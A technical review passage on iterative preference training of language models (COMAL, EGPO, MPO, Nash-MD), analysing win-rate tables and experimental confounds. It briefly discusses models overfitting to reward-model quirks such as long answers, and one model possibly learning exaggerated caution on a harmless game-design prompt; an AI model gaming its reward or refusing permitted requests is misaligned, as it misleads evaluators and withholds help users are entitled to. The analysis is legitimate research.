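In a later experiment, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own grades for four rounds, with new prompts in each. Its LC win rate rose from 8.7% to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%. A self-grading model can therefore keep improving past the third round when its prompts are new. However, the runs differ in many other ways, and this model started from a lower win rate, which left more room for improvement.

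The gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for winning and losing answers shrank to a ninth of its original size over the same four rounds, despite fresh prompts. As the model improves, even its worst answers become decent, so DPO has less to learn from each pair.

Wang and colleagues responded by using the original fine-tuned model's worst answer as the losing response whenever it scored below the current model's worst. This change alone raised the LC win rate after four rounds from 19.9% to 25.7%. The simpler of two explanations for the gain is that the change restores the contrast that had disappeared. The other is that the method, unlike replay in DNO, compares new responses directly with old ones, which could discourage a return to the starting model's behaviour.

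The second study that attributes the problem to prompts is in mathematics. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) counts a solution as correct if its answer matches a reference answer. GPT-4o supplied the reference answers in the first round. In later rounds, the model's own most frequent answer to each problem replaced them. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a test of competition problems, after each round.

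| Model | Prompts in later rounds | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | Same 300,000 each time | 66.7 / 67.8 / 68.6 / 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 160,000 new ones each time | 55.0 / 55.9 / 56.6 / 57.0 / 57.4 / 57.8% |

Jiao and colleagues say such plateaus occur because the automatic labels stop improving and fewer problems remain at a useful level of difficulty. If the model solves a problem in every attempt, or in none, there is no pair of a right and a wrong solution to train on. Adding new problems replenishes the supply of useful ones.

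The mechanism is convincing, but the evidence that new problems removed the plateau is weak. The two models differ in their starting ability and their prompt collections. Jiao and colleagues could not give Mathstral the new problems, because its developers had already trained it on them, and they did not train Llama on repeated ones. Over three later rounds Mathstral gained 1.5 points and Llama 2.0, which is a small difference. Mathstral's final drop of 0.4 points, which counts as the plateau, is the same size as each of Llama's last three gains. Llama continued for two more rounds, but we do not know how Mathstral would have done in them.

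Their programming experiments cast some doubt on the other reason, that labels stop improving. The share of correct automatic test cases was 66.8% in both the second and third rounds, yet the model's score on the programming benchmark APPS rose from 18.0% to 19.1%. The third round added new problems, which again suggests that the supply of problems is the more likely limit.

### Longer runs and direct measures of behaviour

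*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses iterative DPO to train a model to describe in words what another model's internal activations represent. Over up to six rounds, the descriptions improved quickly at first and then more slowly, while repetition within each output grew. The paper therefore selects a checkpoint by validation score instead of using the last one. Outputs for different inputs stayed distinct, so the policy had not collapsed to a single stock answer.

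*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tracks a specific behaviour across rounds, which the benchmark studies do not. The experimenters seeded Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a trait and repeated DPO, each time continuing from the previous model. In most settings the trait grew stronger or held steady, and in some runs it reached an extreme. A rotating policy would have moved away from the trait and then returned to it. These runs look more like the one-way concentration that theory predicts for transitive preferences. Sentences also became much shorter here, so repeated DPO does not always increase length.

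### What large developers do

These are all research experiments, mostly on models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and they provide little evidence about commercial practice. Shen and colleagues cite Llama 3 as a model that Meta trained iteratively on partly synthetic data, but they do not describe its rounds. In their analysis of the IPO loop, Chen and colleagues note that TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, supports moving references. Neither remark shows how many preference rounds a large developer runs, or how it renews its prompts, oracle and reference.

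The search for this report covered research papers but not the developers' own technical reports from 2025 and 2026. The lack of an example here is therefore not evidence that no large developer uses a Nash solver.

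## Eighteen rounds with a moving reference: COMAL

Most of the preference-training runs described so far stopped after three to six rounds, which may be too few for a policy to circle. Liu and colleagues, who designed the three-response game and COMAL, trained two language models for 18 rounds and a smaller one for up to 42. They compared methods that move the reference every round, every few rounds or never.

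### How often the reference moves

As in the three-response game, COMAL runs INPO against a fixed reference for several rounds, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and starts again.

The methods differ mainly in how often the reference moves. INPO mixes the current policy with the reference, which had a weight ητ of one third in these experiments. If the reference moves every round, it equals the current policy, so the mixture does too, and INPO becomes iterative IPO. Plain INPO never moves the reference, while COMAL moves it periodically, every six rounds on the two larger models.

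Liu and colleagues explain that a weak reference limits performance if it never changes, while changing it every round makes training unstable. Fu and Xue give a reason for this instability in iterative DPO. If noisy labels distort the current model, using it as the next reference carries the distortion into the next training objective. Over 18 rounds, COMAL replaces its reference with the current model twice, while iterative IPO does so 17 times.

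Moving the reference from time to time is an older idea than COMAL. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposed copying the policy into DPO's reference after a set number of steps, partly to stop training from lowering the probability of winning responses. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, moved its reference every 400 steps during reinforcement learning. Their schedule was similar to COMAL's, but they were not using it to solve a preference game.

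COMAL's convergence theorem allows approximate solutions if the error at stage t shrinks about as fast as 1/t⁴. The language-model experiments are far from testing this condition. The team divided about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into six parts and used one part per round, so the model trained only once on each prompt before the reference moved. In the three-response game, by contrast, each stage applied 25 updates to the same three responses.

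### An oracle that cannot produce cycles

The two larger models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, which the team first fine-tuned on example answers. In each round the model wrote five responses to every prompt, the oracle picked the best and the worst, and the model trained on these pairs for one epoch. Each 18-round run took about 100 hours on eight GPUs.

To imitate disagreement between annotators, the oracle averaged the verdicts of two reward models, r₁ and r₂:

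P(y ≻ y′) = ½ · σ(r₁(y) − r₁(y′)) + ½ · σ(r₂(y) − r₂(y′))

A mixture of two reward models can produce a cycle, as in the paper's example with weights of 60% and 40%, but not if the weights are equal. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the formula with equal weights exceeds ½ exactly when r₁(y) + r₂(y) > r₁(y′) + r₂(y′). The oracle therefore always picks the response with the higher total reward, and these totals rank all the responses to a prompt.

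Unless there is a tie, one response to each prompt beats all the others, so the Nash policy always gives that response, and small mirror-descent steps approach this policy without a stabiliser. The main experiments therefore cannot show COMAL preventing the kind of cycle it prevented in the three-response game. COMAL's convergence theorem also does not cover them, because it assumes a Nash policy that gives every possible response a positive probability.

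The oracle is still not equivalent to a single reward model. In another of the paper's examples, with equal weights, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.575 each, but A beats C with probability only 0.551. If the current policy almost always gives C, B has a higher win rate than A, so a very large step moves the policy to B first. The next step moves it to A, where it stays. Large steps can therefore cause detours even when the preferences contain no cycle. In their analysis of the IPO loop, Chen and colleagues proved more generally that, for some transitive preferences, a single round can rank the best response anywhere but last, depending on which policy supplied the samples.

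### The collapse at round seven

Liu and colleagues tuned 1/η and found that iterative IPO and INPO both did best at 0.002. On Llama, however, both methods improved for six rounds and then deteriorated rapidly, as measured by their average win rate against the models from all the methods, with the training oracle as judge. Training on Qwen remained stable at 0.002, but training on Llama remained stable for 18 rounds only when the team raised 1/η to about 0.1.

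The IPO and INPO losses set a target of η/2 for the increase in the log probability ratio between winner and loser, which is 250 when 1/η is 0.002 and 5 when it is 0.1. A round of about 300 gradient steps could plausibly reach the target of 5, after which the loss would stop increasing the ratio, but 250 is probably out of reach. Neither setting has a theoretical guarantee. With ητ fixed at one third, the step size is about 150 times the limit in INPO's convergence theorem when 1/η is 0.1 and 375,000 times the limit when it is 0.002.

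The researchers suspect that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was harder to train further because it had already gone through extensive post-training. They did not test this. One way to do so would have been to start from a Llama model that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning.

Round seven was also the first round to reuse prompts. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the language model Ling, found that adding repeated prompts with new responses did not necessarily improve DPO, and that varied, unique prompts were more effective. But Qwen and the Llama run with smaller steps also reused prompts from round seven onward, and neither collapsed. So reuse alone cannot be the cause, though it may have done harm when combined with large steps.

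A loss of variety is another possibility. If the policy has become concentrated, the best and worst of five samples are nearly the same response, yet the target of 250 still applies to them. Training would then push apart the probabilities of almost identical texts. This is a guess, because the paper reports no measure of variety for these runs.

The collapse does not look much like a cycle. The oracle ranks the responses to each prompt consistently, so its rankings for a single prompt cannot produce one. Iterative IPO and INPO also failed in the same round, although only INPO is pulled towards a fixed reference. This suggests a shared cause, such as the data or the step size. Smaller steps removed the collapse, as they might with a cycle, but they would also help against overfitting or a loss of variety.

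Over-optimisation in its usual sense is also a poor explanation, because the scores fell on the training oracle itself. The model may still have overfitted to the training prompts, since the test used different ones.

Cycling is still possible, because win rates between whole models are averages over prompts, and such averages can form a cycle even when the oracle is consistent on every prompt. The team's data could probably rule this out. The plotted averages already include the win rates of the round-seven iterative IPO and INPO models against their round-six predecessors. A cycle would require the newer model to win that match, but the paper does not report the result separately.

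### What changed besides the reference

The table shows how often the training oracle preferred the final COMAL model to each rival on the AlpacaEval prompts. For iterative IPO and INPO at 1/η = 0.002, the researchers used the best checkpoint, which on Llama came from round six. One-pass DPO and IPO trained once on all the prompts, using responses from the starting model.

| Opponent | COMAL's win rate, Llama | COMAL's win rate, Qwen |
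|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| One-pass DPO | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| One-pass IPO | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Iterative IPO, 1/η = 0.002 | 60.3% | 56.9% |
| INPO, 1/η = 0.002 | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Iterative IPO, 1/η = 0.1 | 63.0% | – |
| INPO, 1/η = 0.1 | 86.1% | – |

On Llama, COMAL and INPO used the same procedure and settings for the first six rounds. Apart from random variation, the 64.2% is therefore the final COMAL model's win rate against its own round-six checkpoint. After round six, COMAL both moved the reference and raised 1/η from 0.002 to 0.1. The competing methods kept one value of 1/η throughout, so they either collapsed after a fast start or took small steps from the beginning. The researchers also chose COMAL's schedule knowing that the larger steps had failed.

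The gentler runs help separate the two changes. Iterative IPO at 1/η = 0.1 moved its reference every round for 18 rounds without collapsing, and its final model was about level with the round-six model trained at 0.002 (49.3% against 50.7%). Moving the reference every round was therefore not enough to cause the collapse. INPO did much worse at 0.1, losing 83.2% of comparisons to one-pass IPO. Because the team kept ητ at one third, raising 1/η fifty-fold also raised τ fifty-fold, which tied INPO much more tightly to the starting model.

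The experiments lack a control that runs iterative IPO on COMAL's schedule, with six rounds at 0.002 followed by twelve at 0.1. If this run matched COMAL, the smaller late steps would explain COMAL's lead on Llama. If it fell well short, the lead would probably come from holding the reference fixed for six rounds. A similar control for INPO would need to keep τ at its old value after round six, or the stronger pull would draw the policy back towards the starting model. A follow-up paper, *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), adopts COMAL and its convergence guarantee but leaves large-scale language-model experiments to future work, so it does not include these controls.

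The Qwen comparison is cleaner because all three methods used 0.002 throughout. COMAL and INPO differed only in whether the reference moved after rounds six and twelve, and COMAL won 57.9% of their comparisons. On 805 test prompts, that lead is about four standard errors, even though INPO was represented by its best checkpoint. The team trained each model only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. In the earlier experiments with online IPO, win rates varied by two to four points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead. Moving the reference every six rounds probably helped Qwen satisfy this oracle, but it can't have done so by preventing a cycle in the oracle's preferences, because there was none.

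Periodically moving the reference can help even when training is not a game. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with three reinforcement-learning methods on tasks where a program can check the answer, and varied the reference schedule within each method. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Method | Fixed reference | Moved every 160 updates | Moved every 320 updates |
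|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6% | 42.4% | 42.5% |
| AGRO | 41.5% | 45.1% | 43.9% |
| GGPO | 33.0% | 46.6% | 45.0% |

The best result for each method is an average of three runs, and the other results come from single runs. Moving the reference made no difference to GRPO but raised GGPO's accuracy by more than 13 points. *ARMOR* (2026) also reports that another reinforcement-learning method reached a higher peak when the reference was reset periodically than when it was never reset. A fixed reference can limit a model's improvement simply by keeping it close to its starting point. Relaxing that limit may explain COMAL's lead over INPO on Qwen, but not its lead over iterative IPO, which doesn't permanently constrain the model to stay near its starting point.

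### GPT-4 as the judge

Liu and colleagues computed the pairwise win rates with the same oracle that labelled the training data, because they wanted to measure how well each method optimises the preferences it trains on. They also ran AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with GPT-4 as judge.

| Model | AlpacaEval, Llama | Arena-Hard, Llama | AlpacaEval, Qwen | Arena-Hard, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 21.3 | 14.7 | 22.3 |
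| One-pass IPO | 48.7 | 38.9 | 33.4 | 53.2 |
| Iterative IPO | 50.6 | 43.8 | 42.9 | 64.5 |
| INPO | 51.6 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 62.2 |
| COMAL | 53.5 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 63.0 |

COMAL scores higher than both of the other iterative methods only on AlpacaEval with Llama. Iterative IPO scores higher than COMAL in the other three columns. COMAL's score always differs from theirs by less than three points, and each score has a sampling error of about two points, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The gain from training in several rounds is clearer, especially on Qwen, where every iterative method beats one-pass IPO by at least six points on both benchmarks.

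A head-to-head win rate is on a different scale from a difference between two benchmark scores, but we can roughly convert one to the other if we assume that GPT-4 shared the oracle's preferences and that the Bradley–Terry formula held for whole models. COMAL's 60.3% win rate over iterative IPO on Llama would then correspond to an AlpacaEval score of about 61, but it scored 53.5. On Qwen, the same calculation gives about 50 on AlpacaEval and 71 on Arena-Hard, where COMAL scored 42.2 and 63.0. The AlpacaEval comparison is more informative than the Arena-Hard one because GPT-4 and the oracle judged answers to the same prompts.

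The researchers give two reasons for the Arena-Hard result. They evaluated iterative IPO at its best checkpoint but COMAL at its last, and comparison with a fixed baseline does not measure what COMAL optimises. The first probably explains little, because COMAL's win rate was still rising late in training. The second is fair in principle, since the Nash policy protects against the strongest opponent, but a method that found generally better answers should also do better against a fixed opponent.

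Much of COMAL's extra gain may therefore be specific to the two reward models. Its final model had trained on their outputs for 18 rounds, three times as many as its rivals had on Llama, so it had more opportunity to learn their quirks. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) identifies a bias towards long answers as a commonly reported form of this problem. Liu and colleagues do not give answer lengths for the two larger models or say whether their AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, so it is hard to tell whether length contributed to the gain.

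COMAL's extra rounds did not obviously harm other abilities. On Llama, it scored 77.5% on the GSM8K mathematics test, against 77.0% for the starting model, 73.0% for INPO and 71.5% for iterative IPO. But every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems. In that case, the gap between COMAL and INPO is about one standard error. On HumanEval, a programming test, all three iterative methods stayed within two points of the starting model, while one-pass DPO and IPO lost about 14 points.

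### Forty-two rounds on a smaller model

An earlier experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, which was small enough for the team to run INPO and COMAL for up to 42 rounds, or seven passes over the prompts. Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B served as the oracle and also judged the results. This preference model compares two responses directly, so its preferences could form cycles. Each round consisted of three epochs, and the team chose each round's checkpoint by validation loss.

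COMAL shared INPO's first 12 rounds at 1/η = 0.002. When INPO's progress slowed, the team moved COMAL's reference and raised 1/η to 0.01. Because both changes happened at once, this run has the same confound as the Llama run. The separate INPO run at 0.01 does not resolve this confound, because it used that value from the start and never moved its reference.

| Opponent | COMAL's win rate, best checkpoints | COMAL's win rate, last checkpoints |
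|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO, 1/η = 0.002 | 51.3% | 56.8% |
| INPO, 1/η = 0.01 | 55.2% | 58.4% |

When the best checkpoints are compared, COMAL's lead over the INPO run at 0.002 is within sampling error. The lead is larger at the end of training because both INPO runs started to decline after five passes, while COMAL kept improving until the sixth. Liu and colleagues suspect that INPO had begun to converge or overfit. A developer who had stopped INPO at its best checkpoint would have gained little or nothing from using COMAL instead.

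Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, then fell behind after the first pass as its answers quickly grew longer. The researchers call this a sign of inherent instability. But its win rates against the three non-iterative baselines are identical in the best-checkpoint and last-checkpoint results, so its last checkpoint was apparently also its best, even though the method should circle in a cyclic game. INPO, which has a convergence guarantee in the regularised game, had deteriorated by the end of its run. Growth in answer length and overfitting explain these results more easily than rotation does.

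## Extragradient updates: EGPO

Extragradient methods change the opponent to stop rotation, while COMAL tries to do so by moving the reference. Korpelevich introduced the extragradient technique in 1976 (see Choudhury and Loizou, 2025, *Extragradient Method for (L₀, L₁)-Lipschitz Root-finding Problems*). Zhou and colleagues adapted it to preference training as extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), which keeps the reference fixed. They also trained a model with plain mirror descent under the same settings, and comparing the two is close to a direct test of whether the extra step improves a language model.

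### A trial step and a real step

EGPO solves the regularised game. Each update has two parts:

π_trial(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t) )

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_trial) )

The first line is an ordinary mirror-descent step, which produces a trial policy. The second goes back to π_t and repeats the step, but with win rates measured against the trial policy. Suppose the current policy mostly plays rock. The trial step shifts it towards paper, and scissors does better against that trial policy than before. The real step therefore moves a little less towards paper and a little more towards scissors, which counteracts the rotation. The update is a simplified version of the one in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021). That method keeps a policy for each player, but the players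 in a preference game are interchangeable, so EGPO needs only one policy.

With exact updates, the KL divergence from the regularised Nash policy to the last iterate shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ητ)^T. The proof requires η to be at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. This limit is about 0.05 for ten responses and practically zero if N counts every possible string of text. Noisy win rates add a constant, 4σ² log(3N)/τ, to the bound. If each win rate came from a single yes-or-no comparison (σ² = ¼), the constant would be 34 for ten responses and τ = 0.1, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

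A calculation for the three-response game of Liu and colleagues shows the effect of the extra step. Near the solution, the pull towards the reference shrinks a deviation by a fraction ητ per update. For small steps, rotation at speed ω increases the deviation by a fraction of about η²ω²/2 under mirror descent and shrinks it by the same fraction under EGPO. The table gives the step size above which each method stops converging.

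| τ | Limit on η, mirror descent | Limit on η, EGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.046 | 4.8 |

With a strong penalty the two limits are similar, because the pull towards the reference already damps the rotation. With a weak penalty, EGPO tolerates steps about a hundred times larger. Similarly, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) proved in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the last iterate of online IPO, without an extra step, converges when the regularisation is strong enough. They warn that it may be unstable otherwise.

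### From the update to an IPO loss

SPPO and INPO need an inner optimisation for every new policy, and the error from cutting it short can build up from one round to the next. Zhou and colleagues avoid this inner loop. They show that a single gradient step on an IPO-style loss can carry out each half of the EGPO update:

EGPO loss = ( h(y) − h(y′) − [P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ)]/τ )²

As before, h is the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, and μ is the opponent. The program takes a trial step with μ = π_t, returns to π_t, and takes the real step with μ = π_trial. These steps reproduce the two formulas exactly if the policy stores a separate number for each response and y and y′ are drawn uniformly at random from all responses. If y and y′ are sampled from the current policy instead, the gradient scales the change in each response's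 number by that response's current probability, so the numbers for rare responses hardly change.

In practice, the program estimates the win rates by drawing one response from μ and using the oracle to compare it with y and with y′. A full EGPO update therefore takes four comparisons per pair, and mirror descent in the same form takes two. Ordinary online IPO takes one, because it compares y and y′ directly.

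Uniform sampling cannot be reproduced in a language model because nearly every random string is gibberish. Tiapkin and colleagues call the requirement impractical for this reason. Zhou and colleagues approximate it by sampling from the current model at temperature 2 and allowing only the ten most probable tokens at each position. The responses are more varied, but their distribution is still far from uniform. Temperature 2 roughly takes the square root of probability ratios, so a response that was 10²⁰ times as likely as another is still about 10¹⁰ times as likely.

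Training departs from the theory in other ways. AdamW rescales the gradients, and a step that changes one response's probability also changes the probabilities of others. The convergence theorem does not cover the language-model version, which is best seen as online IPO with more varied samples and a look-ahead.

### Games with 10 and 100 responses

Zhou and colleagues first tested EGPO on games with random win probabilities. The policy was either a table for 10 responses or a small network for 100 responses, as in the tests of optimistic updates above. The win rates were either exact or estimated from 100 samples per update. Within each setting, every method used the same step size.

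The last column of the table is a new calculation of how strongly rotation could affect a small deviation near the solution, as a share of the pull towards the reference. It uses the fact that ω² cannot exceed ⅛ in any preference game.

| Win rates and policy | τ | η | Rotation as a share of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, table | 0.001 | 0.0002 | at most 1.3% |
| Exact, table | 0.01 | 0.02 | at most 12.5% |
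| Exact, table | 0.1 | 0.1 | at most 6.3% |
| Sampled, table | 0.01 | 0.0002 | at most 0.1% |
| Exact, network | 0.01 | 0.003 | – |
| Sampled, network | 0.1 | 0.001 | – |

With exact win rates and a tabular policy, EGPO's duality gap in the regularised game fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts. EGPO was consistently among the fastest methods. Nash-MD levelled off at a larger gap, as its theory predicts. Its policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG, converged only when τ was large. Zhou and colleagues plot the sampled and network runs but comment only on the exact tabular ones.

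EGPO's advantage was largest at τ = 0.01, which the paper describes as the setting closest to the original game. With stronger regularisation, plain mirror descent performed about as well. The plot captions also list runs at τ = 0.001, which is even closer to the original game. EGPO's lead may have been smaller there because the ratio of η to τ, which determines how much the extra step helps, was highest at τ = 0.01.

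Even there, the calculation implies that EGPO should converge at most about 30% faster than mirror descent near the solution. Mirror descent's steps were too small for it to circle in any of the tabular games, so these simulations compare two methods that both converge.

Chen and colleagues later ran a more revealing test in their experiments with optimistic updates, setting τ = 0.001 and tuning each method separately. The learning rate they selected for EGPO was 10 times as large as the one for regularised mirror descent when the policy was a table, and 450 times as large when it was a network. They also found that mirror descent's last iterate differed sharply from its average iterate. Both results fit the theory that, under weak regularisation, the extra step allows larger learning rates.

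### Ten epochs on Gemma 2 2B

For the language-model test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b-it, a chat model with about 2 billion parameters, on the Alpaca instruction dataset. The result served as both the starting model and the reference. They used a second copy of Gemma, fine-tuned on public preference data, to compare pairs of responses. They treated this second model as the ground truth, so they used it both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and harmful requests, and training responses were limited to 64 tokens.

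The baselines included Nash-MD, Nash-MD-PG and magnetic preference optimisation (MPO). *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced MPO, which uses a moving reference. Each method ran for ten epochs, with τ = 0.1 for the methods that use it. The table shows the percentage win rate against the reference after each epoch.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
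|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 62.5 | 70.3 | 74.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| Mirror descent | 55.5 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 70.7 |
| Nash-MD | 56.7 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| MPO | 57.7 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 67.7 | 66.3 |
| Ordinary online IPO | 54.7 | 60.6 | 61.9 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 65.2 |
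| Nash-MD-PG | 53.3 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 54.3 | 55.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.2 | 53.1 |

Mirror descent shows no clear oscillation. Its score rose for six epochs and then stayed between 70% and 72%. From the fifth epoch on, its scores spanned 2.7 points and EGPO's spanned 2.5, so EGPO was hardly any steadier. Fluctuations of this size could be due to chance. Each score comes from ten responses to each of 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points if all 1,000 comparisons are independent. If the ten comparisons on a prompt always agreed, the standard error could be as high as 5 points.

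MPO has the strangest curve, barely moving for six epochs, jumping 13 points in the seventh and losing 5.6 by the tenth. The jump may have followed a change of reference, but Zhou and colleagues do not give MPO's reference schedule for this run. The fall could be the start of a cycle or a sign of overfitting, and they did not compare checkpoints of the same method head to head to find out which.

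The two best checkpoints from each method played against the two best from every other method. The table gives the range of results over the four matches in each pairing.

| Match | Main difference | First method's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO against mirror descent | Trial step | 56–58% |
| EGPO against Nash-MD | Trial policy or blended opponent | 53–56% |
| EGPO against MPO | Method, sampler and code | 51–53% |
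| Nash-MD against mirror descent | Blended opponent | 52–54% |
| Mirror descent against ordinary online IPO | Sampler and form of comparison | 58–59% |
| Ordinary online IPO against Nash-MD-PG | Loss, opponent and code | 61–62% |
| Nash-MD against Nash-MD-PG | Loss, sampler and code | 70–71% |

EGPO won every pairing, but its lead over MPO is within sampling error. The narrow ranges make the results look more precise than they are, because all four matches in a pairing use the same prompts and the same two training runs. (MPO also beat Nash-MD despite a lower score against the reference, which the researchers take as a sign of non-transitive preferences.)

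EGPO leads mirror descent by 4.6 points at the best checkpoints, 4.5 at the last ones, and 4.9 on average over the last six epochs, so choosing checkpoints by the reported metric did not create its lead. The choice matters much more for MPO, whose best model scored 71.9% and whose final model scored 66.3%.

### Whether the trial step caused the lead

The result is surprising given the simulations. At τ = 0.1, mirror descent and EGPO performed about equally well in the random games, but on Gemma EGPO improved more. Every method starts at 50%, and after one epoch EGPO had gained 12.5 points and mirror descent 5.5.

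This early lead is hard to attribute to damped rotation. Mirror descent took a full epoch to gain 5.5 points, so each update must have changed the policy very little. With steps that small, the trial policy is almost the same as the current one, and the two methods should follow nearly the same path at the same speed.

A simpler explanation is that EGPO trained faster because its updates moved the network further than mirror descent's did. Every method had the same peak learning rate, but AdamW uses running averages of past gradients to set the size of each update, and the paper does not explain how EGPO's trial steps affect those averages. Running mirror descent at several learning rates would test this explanation.

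The researchers matched the methods by epochs and acknowledge that EGPO effectively spends two iterations on each update. If the two iterations used separate batches of prompts, EGPO made only half as many real updates as mirror descent, which makes its lead more impressive. If they shared a batch, EGPO used about twice as much sampling, labelling and gradient computation per epoch. The paper reports neither training time nor the number of oracle queries.

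EGPO's extra computation could explain its early lead, since mirror descent after two epochs (63.3%) was about level with EGPO after one (62.5%). It doesn't easily explain the later lead, because mirror descent never passed 72.8% and EGPO reached 74.4% in its third epoch. In theory both methods have the same solution, so a lasting gap means at least one of them stopped short of it. The trial step may have helped EGPO get closer, but a difference in effective step size could also have helped, particularly with a learning rate that decays over the run.

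It is also unclear whether the higher win rate reflects better answers. In one sample prompt, a user asks how to design escape methods for a game about robbing a convenience store. EGPO's model responded with a warning about serious legal consequences and a request not to play with dangerous items, while mirror descent's model started to outline the game. Two published examples are too few to establish a pattern. Using a judge other than the training oracle could have shown whether EGPO was learning an exaggerated caution that this oracle favours. The experiment also covers only one model size and one training run per method.

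### Two versions of Nash-MD

Nash-MD with the IPO-style loss beat Nash-MD-PG in 70% to 71% of comparisons. In log odds, that gap is about three times EGPO's lead over mirror descent. Both versions of Nash-MD use the same game-theoretic stabiliser, a blended opponent with a weight of 0.125 on the reference.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that their loss works better than nested optimisation, but the two runs also differ in sampling temperature and trainer. The IPO-style version used the high-temperature sampler and a custom trainer. Nash-MD-PG sampled at temperature 1 and used the TRL library's trainer, in which the team found and fixed a bug that made it sample from the wrong policy.

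The other matches help separate these factors. Mirror descent and ordinary online IPO use the same kind of loss but different samplers, and mirror descent won 58% to 59% of their comparisons. Ordinary online IPO and Nash-MD-PG share the temperature-1 sampler, and online IPO won 61% to 62%. If win rates combine as in the Bradley–Terry model, these results imply that mirror descent would beat Nash-MD-PG about 69% of the time, close to the observed 70% to 71%. The sampler and the loss therefore both seem to matter, and each made at least as much difference as the trial step.

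The second of these results also agrees in direction with the earlier experiment by Calandriello and colleagues, in which online IPO beat Nash-MD 62.1% of the time on news summaries. The closeness of the figures is partly luck, since the models, prompts and penalties were different. However, Nash-MD with the IPO-style loss slightly outperformed mirror descent here, so Nash-MD's apparent weakness in the earlier comparison may have come from the policy-gradient implementation.

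The shared learning rate may also have hurt Nash-MD-PG. It never scored above 55.2% against the reference, so it had learned little in ten epochs. In Munos and colleagues' original summarisation experiment, the policy-gradient version beat its starting model in about 98% of comparisons. Tuning the learning rate for each method would probably have narrowed the gap on Gemma and could also have changed EGPO's smaller lead.

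## Magnetic, optimistic and proximal-point updates

EGPO's look-ahead requires a second set of comparisons at every update. Three other methods are also designed for stability. Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) pulls the policy towards a reference that changes from time to time. Optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO) uses old win rates to predict the next opponent, and Nash Prox ties the policy to a slowly moving copy of itself.

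### MPO and its frozen opponent

With a suitable definition of the step size, MPO's exact update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_mag(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_t) )

The update blends the current policy with a reference called the magnet, π_mag, then favours responses that beat the current policy. This is INPO's formula with the magnet in place of the fixed reference. Wang and colleagues prove that, as with COMAL, replacing the magnet with the solution of each regularised game eventually leads to the Nash policy of the original game.

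The program that trained their language models works differently. It also samples the opponent's responses from the magnet, and it replaces opponent and magnet together, which saves memory. Against a frozen opponent, a response's win rate does not change. Any number of exact updates between two replacements therefore adds up to

π_new(y) ∝ π_mag(y) · exp( c · P(y ≻ π_mag) ), with c no larger than 1/τ

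This is a single step of ordinary mirror descent with step size c. In the three-response game, every such step moves the policy further from the Nash policy. The convergence theorem therefore does not cover the program, and good results from the program are weak evidence that the magnet damps a rotation.

The paper's evidence of oscillation comes from Kuhn poker, a three-card betting game in which good players have to bluff at random. Wang and colleagues report the duality gap only as a plot, from which they conclude that standard deep reinforcement learning converges poorly in the last iterate even in this game. The result supports the theory in a small game, but the experiment doesn't involve preferences or a language model.

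### Three and four rounds of MPO

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B to answer more safely. They split the prompts equally across three rounds, and a preference model based on another Gemma-2B supplied the labels. A separate cost model scored how harmful the answers were (lower is safer), and GPT-4o compared them with the fine-tuned starting model's answers.

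| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o: wins / losses / ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8 / 21.7 / 26.5% |
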